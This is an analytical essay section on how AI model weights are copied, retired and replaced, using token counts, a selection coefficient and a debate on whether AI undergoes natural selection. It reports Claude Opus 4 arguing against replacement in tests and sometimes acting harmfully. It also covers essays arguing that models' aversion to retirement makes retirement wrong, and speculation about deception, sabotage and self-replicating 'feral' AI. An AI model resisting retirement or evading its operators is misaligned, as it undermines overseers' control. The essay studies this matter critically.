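OpenAI's models last about three or four times as long in the API as in ChatGPT, except for GPT-4o. Businesses build software on the API and need time to test a replacement, whereas a ChatGPT user only has to get used to a different model. The retirements that make the news, such as those of GPT-4o and GPT-5.6, are from ChatGPT, and by themselves they don't reduce the number of loaded copies to zero.

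AI Central cites May 2026 research estimating that the typical service life had shrunk from 18–24 months to 6–12. The dates above also show service lives getting shorter, but most API lives are still longer than a year. The very short ones are all Google's, and in each case Google replaced the model with a close relative. Gemini 3.7 Flash came out on 13 August with an introductory price due to last until the end of December, but by 8 October Google was sending its traffic to 3.8 Flash. On 15 December Google replaces Gemini 4 Argon, which it called its most capable model in October, with Gemini 4 Carbon at the same prices.

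For customers these are probably minor upgrades, much like DeepSeek's October update of V4.1 Flash, but when a weights file is served for only two months, customers have little chance to influence how many copies of it are served. In the example of models A and B, the better model took three periods to go from half of all copies to 82 per cent. If a period is a month, Google would have withdrawn that model before the third period ended.

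When every model is retired on schedule, each one's fitness at the end is zero, however good it was. Use can then matter only while a model is in service. A model that averages 300 copies for two months accumulates 600 copy-months, while one that averages 100 copies for 17 months accumulates 1,700. The second has done far more work, although a count in the right week would have shown a third as many copies of it.

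Notice periods also differ. OpenAI's standard is six months for general models and three for specialised ones, though preview models can be retired with as little as two weeks' notice. Anthropic guarantees 60 days. Google gave Gemini 2.5 Pro users 29 days before the rerouting began and Argon users two weeks, and its changelog shows no advance warning for Gemini 3.7 Flash. Google can give less notice because its customers' programs mostly keep working. A long notice period gives OpenAI's and Anthropic's customers time to compare the successor with rival models.

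### The case against retirement

Anthropic lists four drawbacks of retiring models. Users lose a model they value, and researchers lose a subject of study. Models might also have preferences or experiences that matter morally, which Anthropic calls the most speculative point. The fourth drawback is a safety risk seen in testing. When fictional scenarios told Claude Opus 4 it was about to be taken offline and replaced, the model argued for staying in service, mostly by ethical means. It sometimes took harmful actions when the scenario left it no ethical means.

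Anima Labs, a small research group, thinks that companies should stop retiring models. *On Deprecations* (Tessera and Janus, 2025), written by the group's founders, calls retirements wrong because they are fully or partly irreversible and close off options too early. Some of its arguments are about lost usefulness, cultural heritage and research value, while the more unusual ones concern safety. The founders favour an approach to alignment (getting AI systems to pursue the goals their developers intend) based on cooperation between people and models. They think that regular retirements push both sides into treating each other as opponents, and that attempts to train away a model's wish to continue will be brittle.

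Starlight (2026) wrote a newer essay, *Model deprecations are corrosive to alignment*, on behalf of Anima Labs, but published it unfinished and without the founders' review. Starlight argues from data that many models, above all the older Claude models, are strongly averse to their own retirement, and that retiring them is therefore disrespectful. Newer models are much less averse, but Starlight suspects that they have adapted psychologically to an unhealthy relationship with the company, at some cost to their thinking and emotions.

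The evidence is what models write when asked about being retired. Language models learn from text by people, who mostly do not want to die, so one would expect even a model with no experiences to object. Later training also affects the answers. Anthropic says it trains its models to respond to such situations in more positive ways, which would be enough to explain why newer ones object less. Starlight's account is also hard to test, because under it both strong and weak aversion count as signs of harm.

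If a model that is about to be replaced is more likely to deceive its operators or sabotage their work, that is a safety problem whether or not the model has feelings. Hendrycks expects selection to favour resistance to being switched off. Starlight reports the opposite trend, at least in models' descriptions of themselves, but the developers' training more likely caused it than differences in how many copies they loaded.

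Preserving the weights meets part of the objection, because a retired model could then be run again. It doesn't help users who relied on the model and can't use it in the meantime. Nor does it satisfy someone who believes a model is harmed when nobody runs it, though by that standard too few customers could also harm a model.

In its retirement interview, Opus 3 wrote that it was "at peace" with being retired and asked for somewhere to publish its reflections. Anthropic set up a newsletter, where staff review the model's essays before posting them. Taken at face value, the interview weakens the claim that older Claude models strongly object to retirement. Discounting the interview would mean also discounting the answers that Starlight collected.

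## What the cases show together: estimating differential copying from public numbers

Each case so far covers one or two links in the chain from a model's good answers to its loaded copies, and no company has published enough to follow a single weight file through all of them. The table compares nine of the cases.

| Case | Link it tests | What moved, and by how much | Who decided | Could an outsider see it? |
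| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Claude Sonnet 4, 2025 | Quality to demand | The old version lost about as many tokens as the new one gained | Customers, and apps that changed their defaults | Yes, on OpenRouter |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, summer 2026 | Price to traffic | Tokens rose 13.8-fold | OpenAI and OpenRouter set the price, customers responded | Yes, on one gateway |
| DeepSeek V3 and R1, February 2025 | Traffic to copies | 278 machines at the peak, 227 on average | DeepSeek, following traffic | Only because DeepSeek published it |
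| Alibaba's 47 little-used models, 2025 | Traffic to copies | Chips fell 82 per cent with no fall in demand | Alibaba's engineers | Only through a research paper |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, September file, autumn 2026 | New version to old version's traffic | 41 to 13.5 trillion tokens a week | DeepSeek, other hosts and customers | Tokens yes, copies no |
| Claude, spring 2026 | Demand to traffic | Usage grew at 80 times a year against a plan for 10 | Anthropic | Usage limits yes, unmet demand no |
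| Claude Fable 5, June 2026 | Permission to serve | Customers lost access for 19 days | US government | Yes |
| GPT-4o in ChatGPT, February 2026 | Time in service | Withdrawn while 0.1 per cent of users still chose it each day | OpenAI | Date yes, copies no |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, December 2026 | Retirement to successor's traffic | Requests in the Gemini API went to Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | Date yes, amount no |

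Customers' choices drove the change for the two Sonnets, Luna and DeepSeek's daily cycle, and partly for V4.1 Flash. In the other five cases, a company or a government made the decision, and customers had little influence.

Outsiders can often see how many tokens a model handles on one gateway, but hardly ever how many copies of it are running. Only DeepSeek's February 2025 figures include both traffic and machines, and they cover one day and two weight files, so outsiders cannot plot one file's copies against its traffic for even a month. Any estimate of differential copying from public numbers therefore has to start from tokens.

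### A weekly selection coefficient

Biologists who grow two strains of bacteria together can measure how fast one displaces the other by tracking the logarithm of their ratio. The change per unit of time is the selection coefficient. For two models, A and B, with weekly token counts Q_A and Q_B, it is

s = [ ln(Q_A / Q_B) at the end − ln(Q_A / Q_B) at the start ] / number of weeks

In the replicator equation, s is the difference between the two growth rates, r_A − r_B. Growth in total traffic cancels out because it affects both models equally.

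In the week of 5 to 11 October 2026, the September file of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash handled 41 trillion tokens on OpenRouter and Claude Opus 5.5 handled 5.02 trillion, according to Global Times. Seven weeks later the September file was down to 13.5 trillion, and DonanımHaber puts Opus 5.5 at 6.55 trillion. The calculation is

s = [ ln(13.5 / 6.55) − ln(41 / 5.02) ] / 7 = (0.723 − 2.100) / 7 = −0.197

The September file's lead over Opus 5.5 shrank by about 18 per cent a week, from 8.2 times as many tokens to 2.1 times. At that rate Opus 5.5 would overtake the September file before the end of December.

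Yet neither weight file changed. Anyone can check this for DeepSeek's file, which is public. Opus 5.5 is closed, but a fixed version name normally means fixed weights. The fall came with a newer version of V4.1 Flash, which DeepSeek published on 17 October. The result depends heavily on how one treats that version.

| Comparison | Ratio at the start | Ratio at the end | Weekly coefficient |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
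| September file against Opus 5.5 | 8.2 | 2.1 | −0.20 |
| Both V4.1 Flash files against Opus 5.5 | 8.2 | 17.3 | +0.11 |
| Opus 5.5 against all other traffic on OpenRouter | 0.030 | 0.027 | −0.02 |
| October update against September file (five weeks from 19–25 October) | 1.9 | 7.4 | +0.28 |

The September file lost badly to Opus 5.5 when counting by weight file, but V4.1 Flash beat Opus 5.5 when counting by product. Opus 5.5 also lost share on OpenRouter because total traffic grew faster than its own.

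The decline was also uneven, which the average coefficient of −0.20 does not show. The September file's traffic fell to 32.8 trillion tokens in the week ending 18 October, according to DoNews' *周Token消耗榜丨164万亿近期首次回落，DeepSeek宕机与上新同步上演*, an edition of a Chinese weekly column on OpenRouter's rankings. It then fell to 18.0 and 14.9 trillion in the next two weeks. (The 18.0 is the two files' combined total of 51.6 trillion minus the update's 33.6.) About nine tenths of the whole decline, measured in logarithms, took place in those three weeks. For the following four weeks, the file's traffic stayed between 13.5 and 17.6 trillion.

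Small errors in the source figures matter much less. An error of 10 per cent in any one of the four token counts changes the coefficient by about 0.014. Such errors do occur. Yicai Global reported that OpenRouter's total rose 8.2 per cent to 210 trillion tokens in the week ending 22 November, but the DoNews column had already given 211 trillion for the week before. Starting a week earlier also makes little difference. Global Times reports first-week growth of 60 per cent for V4.1 Flash and 104 per cent for Opus 5.5, and working back from those rates gives a coefficient of −0.20 over eight weeks.

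### From tokens to machines

By the last week of November, the October update was handling 100 trillion tokens a week, or about 165 million a second. On the day DeepSeek described in 2025, its service handled an average of about 39,600 tokens per second per machine, counting cached input. At that rate, the October update would need about 4,200 machines with eight chips each.

This estimate is probably much too high, because it assumes the same mix of cached text, new text and output as in 2025. Public totals don't split the update's tokens into input and output, so I assume 5 per cent are output. About 90 per cent of the update's input was probably cached, as in the earlier estimate for the September file. DonanımHaber reports that customers paid an average of about 0.94 cents per million input tokens for the update. At a host that charges 13 cents for new input and 0.2 cents for cached input,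 that average would mean about 94 per cent was cached.

With 90 per cent of the input cached, the 100 trillion tokens consist of 85.5 trillion cached input tokens, 9.5 trillion new input tokens and 5 trillion output tokens. Processing the new input at DeepSeek's 2025 rate of 32,000 tokens per second per machine takes about 490 machines. Producing the output at 14,800 tokens per second takes about 560. The cached input takes almost no computation, so the total is about 1,050 machines.

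| Assumptions | Machines |
| --- | --- |
| DeepSeek's 2025 overall rate, all tokens counted alike | 4,200 |
| Separate rates, 90 per cent of input cached, 5 per cent output | 1,050 |
| The same, but 10 per cent output | 1,600 |
| The same as the second row, but on H20 chips | 2,400 |
| The same as the second row, adjusted for a smaller model | 350 |

The last row corrects for model size. V3 and R1 use about 37 billion weights for each token, while V4.1 Flash uses 8 billion to read one and 16 billion to write one. If a machine's speed were inversely proportional to the number of weights used, V4.1 Flash would need about a fifth as many machines for reading and fewer than half as many for writing. Real gains would be smaller, because moving data in and out of memory also takes time.

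The rows differ by a factor of 12, and none includes the daily peak, which would add about 23 per cent in DeepSeek's case. The highest figure equals only about 15 per cent of the machines at Colossus 1, the data centre that Anthropic rented in May.

Converting machines to copies widens the range further. The file fits on a single machine, so if every host ran one copy per machine, there would be as many copies as machines. But DeepSeek in 2025 held roughly one complete set of weights for every seven machines. If every host did the same, 350 machines would hold about 50 copies. The range for OpenRouter's most-used model is therefore about 50 to about 4,000 copies, not counting traffic from other sellers.

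The selection coefficient survives these problems better. Let c be the number of tokens a copy handles per week. Then

s(copies) = s(tokens) − [ change in ln(c_A / c_B) ] / number of weeks

Anything that stays constant over the period cancels out, including model size, chip type and a steady share of cached text, so only changes affect the estimate. For example, if new software let hosts of the September file serve 25 per cent more tokens per copy over the seven weeks, while Anthropic's serving of Opus 5.5 stayed the same, the coefficient for copies would be −0.23 instead of −0.20.

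A bigger error comes from hosts that keep a minimum number of copies loaded. In the earlier example of 25 hosts, traffic fell by three quarters but copies fell by only 60 per cent. If hosts of the September file responded in the same proportion, its copies fell by about 10 per cent a week while its tokens fell by 15 per cent, and the coefficient against Opus 5.5 would be about −0.14. Its copies fell faster if some hosts dropped the file altogether, as at least five probably had by 1 December.

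### Fewer tokens, more chips

The cancellation works only for changes over time. A comparison of two different models in the same week still includes every difference between them, the largest of which is model size.

Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, handled 4.37 trillion tokens in the week ending 8 November, according to DoNews' *周Token消耗榜丨新模型集体亮相，匿名“面包块”引新一轮猜谜*. The V4.1 Flash update handled 56 trillion, almost 13 times as many. But Kimi uses 104 billion of its 2.8 trillion weights for each token, so reading a token takes 13 times as much arithmetic as it does for V4.1 Flash. If both models had the same share of cached input, Kimi's chips did about as much arithmetic to read input that week as the update's.

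Kimi's weights are also larger. Compressed as much as DeepSeek's, they would take up about 1.5 terabytes, so one copy would need at least three machines with eight 80-gigabyte chips each. In the same week, the September file handled 17.6 trillion tokens, four times Kimi's total. Suppose a machine running V4.1 Flash handles 40,000 tokens a second and a machine running Kimi handles a tenth of that.

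| | September file | Kimi K3.1 Pro |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Tokens per week | 17.6 trillion | 4.37 trillion |
| Tokens per second | 29.1 million | 7.2 million |
| Machines | 730 | 1,810 |
| Machines per copy | 1 | 3 |
| Copies | 730 | 600 |

Kimi handles a quarter of the tokens but uses two and a half times as many machines and has nearly as many copies. If its machines handled 3,000 tokens a second instead of 4,000, it would have about 800 copies, more than the September file has. A tighter latency target could easily cause a difference of that size.

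Nobody outside Anthropic can make even this estimate for Opus 5.5, because the company doesn't publish the number of weights. Serving its 6.55 trillion tokens could easily take more chips than serving the September file's 13.5 trillion.

### Separating the causes of growth

Token counts can change because of the quality of the weights, the price, the newness of a release, a default setting, the supply of chips or the retirement of a model. In the autumn of 2026 all six affected the models near the top of OpenRouter's ranking, often in the same week.

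Price is the easiest factor to isolate. The Chinese company MiniMax ran M3.1 Flash on OpenRouter free of charge, at first under the anonymous name "Space Bunny Alpha". The model handled 13.7 trillion tokens in its last free week and 6.23 trillion in its first paid week, according to DoNews' *周Token消耗榜丨DeepSeek独占平台四分之一，三位匿名模型“转正”后走向分化*. Its traffic then fell to 5.01 trillion and 3.38 trillion in the next two weeks, a total drop of three quarters, although MiniMax had announced no change to the weights. We can't calculate an elasticity from this, because the logarithm of a price of zero is undefined. Luna's traffic, by contrast, kept growing when its discount ended, but Luna's customers were already paying a very low price, which only rose to a low one.

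The effect of quality is harder to estimate. The October update of V4.1 Flash had the same price as the September version but scored higher on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of work at a computer's command line (42.3 against 31.2), and on DeepSWE, a programming test (77.0 against 74.2). But many customers didn't choose the upgrade, because DeepSeek redirected their requests to it, and a week later the company itself stopped serving the September file. Better quality, the redirect and the retirement all favored the update within eight days, so weekly totals can't separate their effects. The 13.5 trillion tokens that stayed on the old file in late November show only that some usage didn't move.

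Between makers, the ranking by quality was close to the reverse of the ranking by use. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 models took the top five places in the Artificial Analysis index revised on 27 October. Among open models in the week ending 8 November, Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 46 with 4.37 trillion tokens, Tencent's Hy4 scored 35 with 12.8 trillion, and the V4.1 Flash update scored 32 with 56 trillion. Kimi costs far more to run than the other two, so price probably explains much of this. Three models are too few to separate the effects of price and quality, but they show that a higher score didn't bring more tokens by itself.

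At other companies, too, new versions take traffic from old ones. Tencent's preview of Hy4 handled 8.28 trillion tokens in early October. Tencent released the final version on 4 November at the same price. The preview fell to 13th place that week and left the top 20 the next, while the final version rose to 18.1 trillion, according to DoNews' *周Token消耗榜|“面包块”揭晓真身，小米MiMo重返前十*. An evolutionary count would rank the preview among the least fit files of the autumn, although customers appear to have been happy with the product.

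The effects of limited capacity are harder to see in public numbers. On 15 October DeepSeek's chat service and its API for V4.1 Flash were down for nearly five hours. That is about 3 per cent of a week, so the outage can explain at most 1.2 trillion of the 8.2 trillion tokens that the September file lost that week. The update, which was then two days old, had 3.72 trillion. Even if all of those came from the September file, at least 3.3 trillion were lost for some other reason. The September file had grown 60 per cent the week before, so the most likely reason is that one or more large customers had finished a job.

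Unexplained swings of this size are common. Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.6-Flash fell from 11.5 to 3.02 trillion tokens in three weeks, a decline almost three times as steep as the September file's average. It then dropped out of the top 20 and came back a week later with 4.23 trillion. Token volume for Step 5 Preview, from the Chinese company StepFun, fell about 70 per cent in one week and grew 72 per cent in the next. Given such swings, a coefficient of −0.20 over seven weeks is unremarkable, whatever its cause.

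A month later, from 16 November, DeepSeek limited the length of free users' conversations and their daily use, and gave the computing power to paying API customers. OhmyNews' *중국 AI기업들, 미국 GPU로부터 독립하는 4가지 방식* attributes the limits to a lack of chips and data centres. If DeepSeek moved chips from its app to its API, its paid traffic could grow without any extra copies of the weights, and public rankings would show the growth but not the cut in free use. The update handled 59.2 trillion tokens in the week before the limits began, according to DoNews, and 100 trillion in the second week after. Other hosts also serve the model, so the limits can't explain the whole increase, but some of it may be a transfer of this kind.

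### Natural selection or breeding

Differential copying took place in all of these cases. Whether it counts as natural selection depends on how one defines the term, and the question matters because Hendrycks bases predictions about selfish and power-seeking AI on natural selection.

The philosophers Boudry and Friederich, in *The Selfish Machine?*, accept that markets meet Lewontin's three conditions for natural selection. Products vary, new products descend from old ones, and consumers' purchases make some product lines flourish and others die out. But they follow Godfrey-Smith in treating being Darwinian as a matter of degree, with evolving populations placed along several dimensions. In typical natural selection, small variations are plentiful and an individual's success depends on its own features.

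Loaded copies do badly on both counts. Boudry and Friederich call most computer viruses a marginal case because they multiply at different rates but don't mutate. The same is true of copies of a weight file. The September file of V4.1 Flash lost two thirds of its traffic even though its own features did not change.

They consider whether intelligent agents direct the process to be the most important dimension. They compare AI to domestic animals and use the usual biological test of domestication, whether people control reproduction. House cats are only partly domesticated by this test, because most of them choose their own mates. AI models are thoroughly domesticated, since people decide which ones to train, release and load. The table of nine cases supports this, because every row has a human decision-maker or software that people set up.

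Boudry and Friederich's main objection to Hendrycks is that he relies on two definitions of selection. He uses Lewontin's three minimal conditions to establish that selection will act on AI, then predicts selfishness, which is typical of blind selection but not of selection in general. Dogs meet the same three conditions, yet breeders have selected many of them for meekness and obedience. Boudry and Friederich agree with Hendrycks that the difference between natural and artificial selection matters little to the theory, but they think it matters a great deal for predicting what kind of animal results. They also warn that "domesticated" does not mean safe, since people breed fighting dogs and an army could breed lethal AI.

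The obvious reply is that many people's choices can produce a result that none of them intended. Boudry and Friederich concede this about markets. Darwin recognised something similar in what he called unconscious selection, in which people change a breed without planning to by keeping the animals they like best. No customer set out to give V4.1 Flash 45 per cent of OpenRouter's tokens, and nobody planned for the September file to be the gateway's third most used model five weeks after its maker stopped serving it.

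*Evolvable AI*, by the biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels, separates "breeder" scenarios, in which people set the criteria and control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises in an open environment. They object that Boudry and Friederich assume central control. Where weights are open, they argue, copying and changing them takes few resources and many different people select, which "looks less like husbandry and more like ecology". Boudry quotes them in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?* and answers that many breeders are still breeders, like the thousands of farmers who produced medieval crop varieties through separate and often unconscious choices. He thinks a variety of selectors even makes it less likely that all AI will converge on one type, such as a selfish one.

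Boudry's argument in this exchange better describes the copying of V4.1 Flash. Each of the 25 or more hosts chose to load the file and can unload it at any time. But because the weights are open, no single breeder controls the whole population, so no one party can stop all the copying.

Müller and colleagues have a stronger objection, about which traits people select for. Farmers bred animals for fur, milk or size, none of which made the animals harder to control. Developers and customers select AI for intelligence, and humans' control of animals depends on humans being more intelligent. Boudry replies that decades of selection for stronger chess programs haven't made those programs harder to control. The comparison is weak because a chess program only chooses moves in a game, while a model that writes software and uses tools has many more ways to get around its operators.

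Customers can also select only for traits they notice. *On the Origin of Species* describes this as a general limit of breeding: "Man can act only on external and visible characters". Eicher's simulation makes much the same assumption. If GPT-4o's critics are right, its flattery is a real example. Boudry would call this breeding with bad results, as when tobacco companies made cigarettes more addictive. Under either name, the harm is the same, and the developer can remedy it by noticing the trait and training it out.

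The name does matter for Hendrycks's more extreme predictions. Boudry thinks a drive for self-preservation would require either deliberate programming or thousands of generations of blind selection. There have been very few generations so far. DeepSeek released four Flash files between 23 April and 17 October, about 59 days apart, and at that pace a thousand generations would take 160 years. Hendrycks expects the pace to change completely once AI systems develop their own successors, and writes that many generations could then pass in minutes. Boudry and Friederich answer that systems intelligent enough to do this would plan their own development, so they would not be subject to blind selection either.

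Both sides agree that AI systems would be much more dangerous if they copied themselves without human supervision, which Boudry and Friederich call going feral. They disagree about how close this is. Boudry considers Müller and colleagues' warnings overstated, though he supports a ban on self-replicating agents. In *Reply to Boudry*, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) appeal to the precautionary principle, under which a lack of scientific certainty is no reason to postpone measures against serious harm. None of the nine cases involved a model copying itself. Gateway token rankings would be a poor way to detect one that did, because a copy running without an operator would not need to sell its output.
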